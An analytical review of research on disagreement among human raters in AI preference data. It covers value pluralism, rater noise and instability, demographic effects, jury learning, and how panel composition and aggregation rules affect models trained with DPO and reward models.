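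The largest of the three projects, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), began by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The team had prepared three of the responses to differ in values. Two leaned toward opposite poles of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. The two main dimensions came from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

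In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle of both value dimensions, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of which corner a rater falls into. Nearly all of the 21 language models the team tested on the same prompts landed in the secular, self-expressive corner when they answered in English. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. The team designed the responses to bring out differences in values, so the survey probably overstates how much people would disagree about ordinary chatbot answers.

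In ordinary preference data, a diverse panel may look unanimous simply because the answers it compares are nearly identical. If all the candidate answers are secular, for example, the ratings can't show whether religious and secular raters disagree about religion. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from one model in the usual way, the set contained a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent. They then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

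### Error, ambiguity and values

Two raters can label the same item differently because one made a mistake, the item or the question is unclear, they want different things, or one of them would have answered differently on another day. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the labels look the same in every case.

| Source of disagreement | If the same rater labels the item again | What adding raters does | What a developer can do |
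|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Often changes, unless the rater misunderstood the rules | Cancels errors that are independent | Clearer rules, training, attention checks |
| Ambiguous item or question | May or may not change | Reveals a split without its cause | Rewrite the question, ask for reasons |
| Different values | Usually stays the same | Measures the split more exactly | Keep the shares, choose the panel deliberately |
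| Instability in one person | Changes | Cancels shifts that have no common direction | Repeat some items, record when and how people worked |

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), human raters and language models labeled conversations against written definitions of harm. The researchers examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed about intent. Some raters had assigned a conversation to a neighboring category, such as financial harm, instead of judging it against the given definition. Others had reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the definition. Both are errors under the designer's definitions, but a rater who finds any death threat harmful is also expressing an opinion, so that label would be good data in a study of opinion.

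Raters can disagree because an item is ambiguous. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, had 637 people rate AI-generated images for harm and collected 5,372 of their comments. Many comments were about distorted faces or images that didn't match their prompts. One rater wrote of a picture of red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint." Two people with the same views about violence could disagree about that picture if only one mistook the paint for blood.

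Raters can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the ambiguity. A developer who mistakes this for a difference in values might build three personalized models when a clearer question would have been enough.

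Differences in values are the hardest to isolate. Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo, in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), look for them in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that raters sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. They find that 42.6 percent of all disagreement lies at the boundary between hateful and offensive, and conclude that raters "hold different values about where hate begins". The concentration is moderate, since an even spread across the three possible boundaries would put about a third of two-way splits at each one. A vague definition of hate could also produce it, so establishing that values are the cause would require separate evidence about what the raters believe.

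The same analysis is more convincing about the effects of training on majority labels. A classifier trained this way was right about 80 percent of the time on posts the raters agreed on and 58 percent on disputed posts. Part of that drop is unavoidable when the majority label is the answer key, because even the raters match the majority only two-thirds of the time on average when they split two to one. More worrying, the classifier's average confidence was still 0.71 when it got boundary posts wrong, so a developer who looked only at its output would get little warning that people had disagreed.

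Keeping the minority labels didn't solve this. A classifier trained on the share of raters who chose each label lost the same 22 points on disputed posts. One that modeled each rater separately lost 28, though its confidence when wrong was lower (0.495). Three later attempts to fix the problem also failed. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that it has to be fixed earlier, in the design of the rating task. Their results are consistent with this but don't show that a redesigned task would work.

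*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labeling from 2020 to 2025 and describes a common practice of treating disagreement as noise and removing it by vote. DICES was meant as an alternative, but Aroyo and colleagues concede that they can't yet reliably tell whether disagreement comes from sincere differences of belief or from mistakes and badly designed questions.

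### The same rater on another day

The simplest way to check whether a rater's answers are stable is to ask the same question again. *Consistency is Key* (2025) reviewed research on natural language processing and found that papers rarely report how consistent raters are with themselves. In its own experiments, raters gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four tasks.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their own preference judgments. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6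 percent when they had called it slightly better. The other 32 percent includes changes to "about the same" as well as reversals. Because the sample is small, the margin of error on the overall figure is at least 10 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

Even so, 68 percent has an uncomfortable implication. Suppose a rater has a settled leaning on each pair and reports it with probability a, independently each time. Treating every change as a reversal, the chance of giving the same label twice is

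a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68,

which gives a = 0.8. Two different people with identical leanings would then also agree only 68 percent of the time. The 73 percent agreement among InstructGPT's raters, on a different task, is therefore compatible with a panel whose members all want the same thing.

Random instability of this kind shrinks score gaps without reversing them. If 70 percent of a population leans toward A and each rater's label matches their leaning 80 percent of the time, the share of labels favoring A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the Bradley–Terry gap drops from 0.85 to 0.49. More labels would make the 62 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't move it toward 70. A developer would need to retest raters to know how much to correct the estimate.

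Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In one of them, PRISM, they found 683 such pairs, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of them. One participant scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer with no opinion behind it. Another participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That person may have had real but competing reasons and weighed them differently each time, perhaps finding the reply balanced at first and evasive later.

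The researchers classed 25 of the 44 inconsistent scores on exact repeats as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These figures cover only cases already picked for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. PRISM participants scored several answers side by side, so the greeting may have looked worse next to a livelier answer.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), has 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were chosen because people disagree about them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the less consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6 percent of cases.

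That figure shows how much a routine quality filter can change a dataset, but not whether the filtered labels are better. Prompts that divide people have ratings close to the threshold between labels, so removing many raters at random would also flip some of them. The scale may also create part of the pattern, since a person who marks almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Keeping the consistent raters also keeps the stricter ones, so the filter unintentionally changes the mix of opinions on the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits did little to explain who was inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

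A person's ratings can also change over months. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored some images again after six months, with a weighted κ of 0.54 between the two rounds. After examining the images whose scores differed, the researchers concluded that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the pictures represented people. If so, the later scores may be better, and averaging the two rounds would partly obscure what the rater had learned.

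Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress, for example from reading disturbing material, could shift many raters together and change which answers they reward. In their model, a reward model blends the states raters were in while working, just as it blends the groups on a mixed panel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose A over B 60 percent of the time when rested and 40 percent when strained. If 70 percent of the labels come from strained raters, A is chosen in 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 of comparisons, so B scores higher. Hiring a thousand more people under the same conditions would give the same wrong result, and κ wouldn't reveal the error because the raters would shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes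 from content moderators, with much less from people who compare chatbot answers. Testing the hypothesis would require records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which published datasets seldom include.

### How much a rater's group predicts

Some group differences are large. In one DICES conversation, a user says they are going to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70 percent called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters.

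Homan and colleagues picked that conversation as an illustration, but they also analyzed both DICES samples together, covering 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. They used multilevel models, which estimate an effect for each group and each combination of groups while pulling estimates from small groups toward the average. Race and gender interacted strongly, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, so adding the separate effects of being a woman and being South Asian would miss part of the pattern. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted most strongly to how harmful a conversation was. However, only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so their ratings are weak evidence about the wider Indigenous population.

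Intersectional results can also fail to carry over to another dataset. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, studied Americans' ratings of how offensive comments on cable-news videos were. They used Krippendorff's α to measure how closely each group's most popular verdict on each comment agreed with everyone else's. Democrats scored 0.321 and women 0.415, but Democratic women scored only 0.085, by far the lowest of any group. In a second dataset, of toxic social media comments, Democratic women scored 0.334, among the highest, so their low agreement in the first dataset did not reflect a general trait of the group.

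The same study contains a less dramatic pair of numbers that I think matters more for panel design.

On the news comments, people who shared a party disagreed almost as much as people who didn't. Democrats' individual ratings had an α of 0.176 with one another and 0.148 with everyone else's, while Republicans agreed slightly less with one another (0.139) than with everyone else (0.154). One group also could not easily stand in for another. When Democrats predicted what Republicans would find offensive, their majority verdicts matched the Republicans' own with an α of only 0.247, compared with 0.354 when Independents made the same predictions.

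Information about raters' demographic groups also did little to improve predictions of their individual labels in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, with a separate output layer for each rater. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without group layers, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones (the score weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally). No difference for any group was statistically significant.

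The model in that test already had other labels from each rater, so group membership might still help predict the labels of new raters. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, including the DICES safety ratings, with 2,614 raters. The team trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary ID number. For raters in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. For new raters, demographics barely improved predictions.

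The small gain for familiar raters was misleading because it came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the description identified them individually. People with common profiles showed no consistent gain. The raters were all in the United States and the researchers used only four traits, so nationality, religion or politics might predict more. The researchers also cite a contrary result by Fleisig and colleagues, whose model predicted individual ratings better from demographics than from the rater's identity.

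The lynching conversation shows why the findings on groups and on individuals are compatible. About 25 of the 48 Black and White raters called it unsafe, so guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right 52 percent of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for Black raters and "not unsafe" for White raters would be right 67 percent of the time. Even on this conversation, which was chosen for its racial gap, race accounts for only about 12 percent of the variance in labels. If two groups of equal size differed by 10 points, say 45 and 55 percent, group membership would account for 1 percent.

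The 2023 paper takes its title from the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's view from a group average. *PluriHarms* found that raters' traits, such as education and experience of toxic content, explained disagreement partly through their interaction with the prompt's topic. A rater's race may strongly affect ratings of a conversation about lynching but hardly affect ratings of one about medical advice. A model that learns one adjustment per group from a broad mix of texts will average out most of these differences between topics.

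A modest difference between individuals can still decide a panel's vote, because the vote adds up many small leanings. If nine raters judged the lynching conversation independently at the rates above, a majority of an all-White panel would vote "unsafe" 19 percent of the time, and a majority of an all-Black panel about 90 percent of the time. Quotas can therefore matter even when demographics predict individual judgments poorly. But they can't guarantee that the people chosen hold views typical of their group, and a panel with one or two seats per group may easily include someone who doesn't.

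Recruiting by opinion might come closer to what the developer wants. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues on labeling sexism, in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. The developer would have to decide which views are relevant and ask raters about them before hiring. Recruiting this way would also leave open whether raters would still disagree after talking to one another, and how much of any difference reaches the trained model. Later experiments with PRISM and with American and German raters have tested the second question.

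## Experiments that change the panel and measure the trained model

Disagreement among raters matters to users only if it affects the trained model. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some train one model to predict each rater's judgments separately, then change which raters' predictions count. Others train several models on different people's labels and compare the answers those models write. Most reported effects are modest, and the panel's representativeness probably explains less of the largest one than it first appears.

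### Filling the jury after training

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) took the first approach with a model that detects toxic comments. Their data covered 107,620 social media comments, and five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each one from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). With ratings of 1 or more counted as "toxic", two raters of the same comment disagreed 36 percent of the time.

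A standard classifier learns one answer per comment. Gordon and colleagues borrowed instead from recommender systems, which predict how much a viewer will like a film from what that person and similar people liked before. Their model takes the text of a comment, the identity of a rater, and the groups the rater belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. It predicts the rating that person would give, even if nobody in the training data has seen the comment.

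A developer then allocates the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters from the dataset, predicts each juror's rating, and averages the twelve. It repeats this process 100 times and reports the median of the 100 averages, a method called median-of-means. An unusual draw or a bad prediction for a few jurors has little effect on the verdict, but an error that the model makes about most jurors still affects it.

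Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts an average rating of 1.3 from women and 0.6 from men for a comment. A jury of six women and six men averages 0.95, just under the threshold for "toxic". A jury of seven women and five men averages 1.01, so the comment is classified as toxic. Gordon and colleagues call the second jury a counterfactual jury, and their software can search for the smallest change in seats that reverses a decision. A developer can also vary the jury by topic, with more women for comments about women.

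Averaging jurors' ratings can produce a different label than a majority vote. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, although a majority vote would have labeled it non-toxic, nine to three.

The model's predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every rater. The error rose to 0.81 when the team removed the rater's identity but kept the group memberships. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing who the rater was. This fits a later finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that an arbitrary ID number predicts a rater's labels much better than demographics.

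Even so, pooling led to larger errors for some groups than for others. The standard classifier's error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, while the jury model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65. For the average verdict of ten raters, the jury model's error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier on averaged labels. The jury model had an advantage in that test because it was given the ten raters' identities.

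To find out what juries people would choose, the team asked 18 moderators of online communities to each design one for an imaginary platform, and analyzed 16 of the juries. Non-White jurors held about three-quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share in the dataset, which was about one-quarter. On average, these juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments.

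That figure combines the effects of two changes, because the jury model differs from the standard classifier in how it works as well as in who sits on the jury. Some verdicts would therefore have flipped even with the dataset's own mix of raters. Running the jury model with both the original mix and the moderators' jury would isolate the effect of composition. Gordon and colleagues also found that raters disagreed more about the comments that flipped (46 percent of the time, against 37 percent for the rest). This is consistent with an effect of composition, but borderline comments are also the most likely to flip when anything about a classifier changes.

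Either way, replacing about half of the jury changed only about one verdict in seven, though in a large moderation system that could be a great many comments.

Gordon and colleagues measure their method against the current views of the people the developer seats, and they don't claim that a jury finds the correct answer. They point out that a developer who seats racist jurors will get a racist classifier. The simulated jurors vote without hearing one another, so the method can show how a different panel would vote but not how the same panel would vote after deliberating.

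Jury learning needs a record of each rater's traits, which raises privacy problems. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a way to preserve the proportions of rater opinion without that record. The method learns a set of reward functions so that, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score one response higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 30 percent of raters prefer response B, about 30 percent of the functions score B higher. Because the functions don't correspond to groups, a developer can't give a particular group more weight.

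### Training on one group's labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, changed the panel before training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to often hostile prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on five-point scales. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

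The team got a wide range of answers by telling a language model without safety training to write as different kinds of people, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Zhang and colleagues found that a panel can't teach a model about differences in values if the candidate answers barely differ, so this variety probably made the results depend more on the choice of raters than they would with ordinary preference data.

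The groups rated answers differently. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio, which makes the gap sound larger than it is. If 40 percent of women agreed that an answer was toxic, the estimate implies that about 35 percent of men would. For emotional awareness, the estimates imply that if 40 percent of White raters found an answer emotionally aware, about 49 percent of Black raters would, and if 40 percent of liberals did, about 46 percent of conservatives would. Raters also disagreed a lot within each group, with Krippendorff's α for toxicity ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

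The team then fine-tuned seven open language models with DPO, training a separate copy on each group's ratings. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' outputs.

| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference, averaged over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness (yes or no) | +0.049 |
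| White raters' ratings minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness (yes or no) | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and none carried over to the other quality. They were small compared with the effect of training itself. Fine-tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the change from replacing men with women. The choice of algorithm also mattered more than who gave the ratings. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that used the ratings as rewards, lowered it by only 0.020.

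Black and conservative raters gave answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Leniency alone shouldn't cause this, because DPO learns from which of two answers got the higher mark, and adding a point to every mark doesn't change that. But lenient raters may give many answers the same high mark, and a tie presumably yields no preference pair. Their ratings could then have produced fewer pairs than the same number of ratings from other raters.

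It is also possible that GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness are closer to those White and liberal raters would give. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time on 50 answers, but that is little evidence of whether Black or conservative users would agree. If the models are to be measured against the views of the group that supplied the ratings, members of that group would have to judge them. A model could score lower with GPT-4o-mini and still be the one its own raters would prefer.

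The statistical tests are better evidence about language models than about panels. Seven models gave similar results, so another model trained on the same ratings probably would too. But all seven learned from the same raters, so their agreement can't show what another sample of women or conservatives would have produced. The study had 138 Black raters, which limits the comparison involving them to 690 ratings on each side. Each person rated five answers chosen at random, so about two-thirds of the answers in one group's training data would be missing from the other's. The study didn't compare two random groups of similar raters, which would have shown how large a gap can arise from chance and from rating different answers.

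### Votes, averages and the amount of data

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters fixed and changed how they combined the toxicity ratings. This experiment is one of the few that directly measure how an aggregation rule affects a trained model.

| Aggregation rule | Labels that reach training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| All labels kept | Every rating, about three per answer | −0.242 |
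| Average | One per answer, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | One per answer, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | One per answer | −0.146 |
| Consensus only | One per answer, for unanimous answers only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains information about safety, which majority voting and consensus filters discard.

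The amount of training data complicates this reading. The team equalized the number of ratings when comparing demographic groups, but the supplement describes no such step for the aggregation rules. According to the supplement, the consensus rule leaves fewer examples. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the answers, so the rule would have kept around 260 of the 1,761. The consensus model may have done poorly simply because it trained on about a seventh of the items. The model trained on every rating had about three times as many labels as those trained on averages or votes.

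Averages, votes and random picks, however, all supply one label per answer, so comparing them is much fairer. Averaging beat majority voting by 0.071, which the number of labels can't easily explain. Using all the ratings instead of averages gained only another 0.013, despite supplying three times as many labels. Averaging gives an answer rated 1, 3 and 5 the same label as one rated 3, 3 and 3, so information about how far raters disagreed can't be what made it work so well.

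A simpler explanation is that averages are less noisy. With about three raters and five categories, there is often no majority. If two raters disagree, or three give three different ratings, the majority-vote rule picks one of their ratings at random. Majority vote was therefore often the same as using one rater, and the two rules had nearly the same effect (−0.158 and −0.146). An average uses every rater's judgment and cancels some of their errors. It also lets a dissenting rater move the label toward their view. The experiment can't separate these two benefits.

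Noise is a likely cause because of how the training pairs are made. The accepted response is the one with the higher rating, and since each person rated only five random answers, the two ratings in a pair probably came from different people. In some pairs, equally toxic answers will then have different ratings because one rater was stricter than the other. Averaging over three people reduces this problem.

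The rating scale results need similar caution. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a yes-or-no version. The team made the coarser versions by merging categories in the same data, and dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version, so these models had fewer distinctions and probably fewer pairs to learn from.

For a developer who judges a model by a rule such as "write less toxic text", these results are a good argument against filtering for consensus and against having two or three people vote on a five-point scale. The toxicity score doesn't measure how closely the trained model's preferences match the split among raters, so the results don't show which method best preserves a population's current views.

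### Drawing a panel by lottery

Ali and colleagues compared groups. A developer who wants one model for a whole country would more likely try to build a panel that resembles its population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did this with sortition, a lottery with quotas that organizers of citizens' assemblies use to select members.

Many possible panels usually satisfy the quotas, and some people in the pool fit into more of them than others. The LEXIMIN algorithm chooses the lottery over these panels that makes the lowest selection probability of anyone in the pool as high as possible. It breaks ties by maximizing the second-lowest probability, then the third-lowest, and so on.

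For example, a pool might contain five people: Ann (an older woman), Beth (a younger woman), Carl (an older man), and Dan and Ed (both younger men). A panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one older and one younger member. Only three panels qualify: Ann with Dan, Ann with Ed, and Beth with Carl. LEXIMIN selects each panel with probability 1/3. Ann therefore serves with probability 2/3 and everyone else with probability 1/3, and no other lottery gives the person least likely to serve more than a 1/3 chance. If an organizer tossed a coin to decide between Ann and Beth, Dan and Ed would each have only a 1/4 chance.

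Sana and colleagues applied this to PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations scored by people born in 75 countries. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, within 10 percent of each target. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 available raters.

The Hard Panel method draws one panel by lottery and trains only on its members' preferences. The Soft Panel method keeps every rater but weights each by their probability of being drawn. Both methods also divide a rater's influence by the number of pairs that person supplied, so supplying more pairs doesn't give a rater more influence.

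The two methods are closely related. Write L(i) for the average training loss on rater i's pairs, π(i) for that rater's chance of selection, and k for the size of the panel. Then:

Hard Panel loss = (1/k) × sum of L(i) over the members drawn

average Hard Panel loss over all draws = (1/k) × sum of π(i) × L(i) over everyone = Soft Panel loss

In the five-person example, averaging over the three possible panels gives Ann a weight of 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. The Soft Panel assigns the same weights directly: 2/3 divided by 2 for Ann, and 1/3 divided by 2 for each of the others.

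The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO separately on the Hard Panel, the Soft Panel, all of PRISM, unweighted, and a sample of Americans that PRISM's creators had matched to the census. To test the resulting models, GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

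| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Times training used each pair | Rivals beaten per ranking (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | About 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | None | None | None | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the all-PRISM model 61.8 percent of the time, and the Soft Panel model beat it 52.0 percent of the time. The five models ranked in the same order for the versions of Llama with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative panel brings a model closer to the public's values.

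### Did representativeness cause the gain?

The gap between the Hard and Soft Panels is the main reason to doubt that the mix of raters caused most of the improvement. Both panels are meant to match the same mix of Americans, and the Soft Panel has ten times as many raters, so training on it should have produced most of the improvement if the mix were the main cause. But the model trained on the Hard Panel beat 0.53 more rivals per ranking than the model trained on all of PRISM, while the model trained on the Soft Panel beat only 0.08 more, about a seventh of the gain.

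This doesn't strictly contradict the identity, under which the losses are equal only on average. A model trained on an average of many panels can perform differently from the average of many models trained on one panel each. Still, the two results share a target population, so something else must explain the difference between them.

One possible explanation is chance in the selection of the panel. Sana and colleagues drew a single Hard Panel, and another drawn under the same quotas might have done better or worse. Their 95 percent interval for the 61.8 percent win rate, 60.2 to 63.4, covers variation in the judging but not between panels, because they obtained it by resampling GPT-5.2's rankings. They also summarized the rankings with six statistical methods, nearly all of which gave the same order. But all six used the same rankings of the same trained models, so their agreement doesn't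 show whether another panel would produce similar results.

Training on a small dataset could also explain the differences between the models. Every model got the same number of updates, so training went through the Hard Panel's pairs about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. The fewer pairs a dataset had, the better its model did. Sana and colleagues noticed part of this problem, that the Hard Panel and US-sample models had moved further from their starting point than the others. They retrained both for fewer steps until the distances matched. The models' ranking stayed the same, but training still used each Hard Panel pair about 12 times.

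That retrained model was trained on its pairs about as many times as the original US-sample model was on its own, yet it scored much higher (2.44 rivals beaten against 2.12, though in separate rounds of judging). Repetition therefore probably doesn't explain the Hard Panel's lead over the US sample, but it could still explain much of the lead that both have over the models trained on everyone.

Sana and colleagues gave each rater equal weight in the Hard and Soft Panels but not in the all-PRISM model, where a person who supplied 80 pairs has four times the influence of one who supplied 20. The Soft Panel's 52 percent win rate over that model thus reflects both the lottery and the equal weighting, and the weighting might account for the whole advantage. Training on all of PRISM with equal weight per rater and no lottery would test this with little extra work. They also describe no equal weighting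 for the US sample, so the weighting could have contributed to the Hard Panel's lead there too.

The panel was also not very American, with only 56 of its 145 members in the United States and another 27 in the United Kingdom. The quotas matched US proportions of groups such as widowed people and Catholics, but people from any country could fill them. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise, since limiting the pool to Americans would have made the quotas harder to meet. The test, however, used principles from the US public. If matching that public were what mattered, one would expect the sample of Americans to do at least as well as a panel whose members mostly lived elsewhere.

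Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN itself may explain the Hard Panel's lead over the US sample, because it protects people in scarce groups from having almost no chance of selection and treats people with the same traits equally. But these properties describe how the lottery selects people, and the model learned only from the 145 people selected. It would have learned the same things from them however they were chosen.

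The evidence is mixed for the claim that larger models benefit more from representative panels. The Soft Panel's lead over all of PRISM grew with model size, from 0.04 to 0.05 to 0.08 rivals per ranking. The Hard Panel's lead rose from 0.49 to 0.56, then fell to 0.53.

A convincing test would draw perhaps ten panels under the quotas and ten random panels of 145 people, with equal weight per rater and the same number of pairs in each. If the quota panels did better by more than random panels usually differ from one another, representativeness would be the best explanation. With one panel, the experiment shows that training on a small, selected group of raters can beat training on everyone, but not whether the group needed to resemble the public.

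### What the AI judge can't settle

Sana and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write the questions and rank the answers, and no person checked either against the views of the US public. Repeated rankings of the same answers agreed well, with an average Kendall τ of 0.78 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). But all of these rankings came from GPT-5.2, so the figure measures the model's consistency, not whether Americans would agree with its rankings.

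GPT-5.2 was also slightly biased toward longer answers, which won 53.7 percent of the time. That is a bigger advantage than the Soft Panel had over all of PRISM. For length alone to produce the Soft Panel's 52 percent, its answers would have to be the longer ones in about 77 percent of comparisons. That seems unlikely, but biases unrelated to values could produce win rates this close to 50 percent.

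The starting models add to the uncertainty. Sana and colleagues used versions of Llama that had not yet been trained for conversation, so that earlier alignment training couldn't affect the results. Such a model can improve a great deal just by learning to answer clearly and stop. GPT-5.2's preference for the Hard Panel's answers may reflect this kind of improvement, which training 20 times on the same few thousand good answers could produce regardless of who chose them.

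*PLURAL* (Agarwal et al., 2026) presents a global dataset for steering models towards particular values and reports that people judged the aligned responses to be more representative of their national values. Such judgments are a more direct measure of whether a model reflects present views than any automatic score, because they come from the people who hold those views.

Neither Sana and colleagues nor Ali and colleagues report how their panels changed the learned reward. Both used DPO, so the reward is only implicit. One could calculate it for pairs of responses that new raters had compared, and see whether the Hard Panel's model predicts Americans' choices better than the all-PRISM model does. A model's text is an unreliable substitute for the reward, because DPO does not determine which unseen responses become more likely. Two panels could therefore teach nearly the same ranking of responses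 and still produce models that write differently.

### Comparing reward models directly

Explicit reward models make the question easier to study because researchers can give several of them the same pairs and compare the scores. But differences between published reward models are hard to trace to raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines whose opinions seven reward models favor, including ones from OpenAssistant, Berkeley and Peking University. These models differ in their underlying language models and training data as well as in whose preferences they learned.

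PRISM allows better control. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained one explicit reward model on the pooled preferences of 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. The model correctly predicted 64 percent of the time which of two responses a new person had scored higher. A researcher could train reward models on different panels and test each one on the same 278 people.

With about 5,400 test pairs, the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is at least 1.3 percentage points, and larger in practice because each person supplied many pairs. A single comparison could therefore easily miss a one-point improvement from using a representative panel.

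Raj's main concern was that people use the scoring scale differently. One rater's 60 may be another's 85, and some spread their scores widely while others bunch them together. Raj estimated an adjustment for each rater from that person's earlier scores, keeping it closer to the average adjustment when the rater had few earlier scores. This cut the typical error in predicting scores on PRISM's 100-point scale from 25.5 to 23.3. It didn't change how often the model picked the right one of two responses, because shifting or stretching a person's scale doesn't change the order of their preferences.

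Demographics barely predicted these habits. Raj tested six traits, and the only effect that held up was a link between gender and how high a person's scores were in general, which accounted for 1.8 percent of the variation. Demographic quotas therefore can't be relied on to balance strict and lenient scorers. This matters little when each preference pair comes from a single person, but more when a developer averages scores across people, as with a jury of predicted raters.

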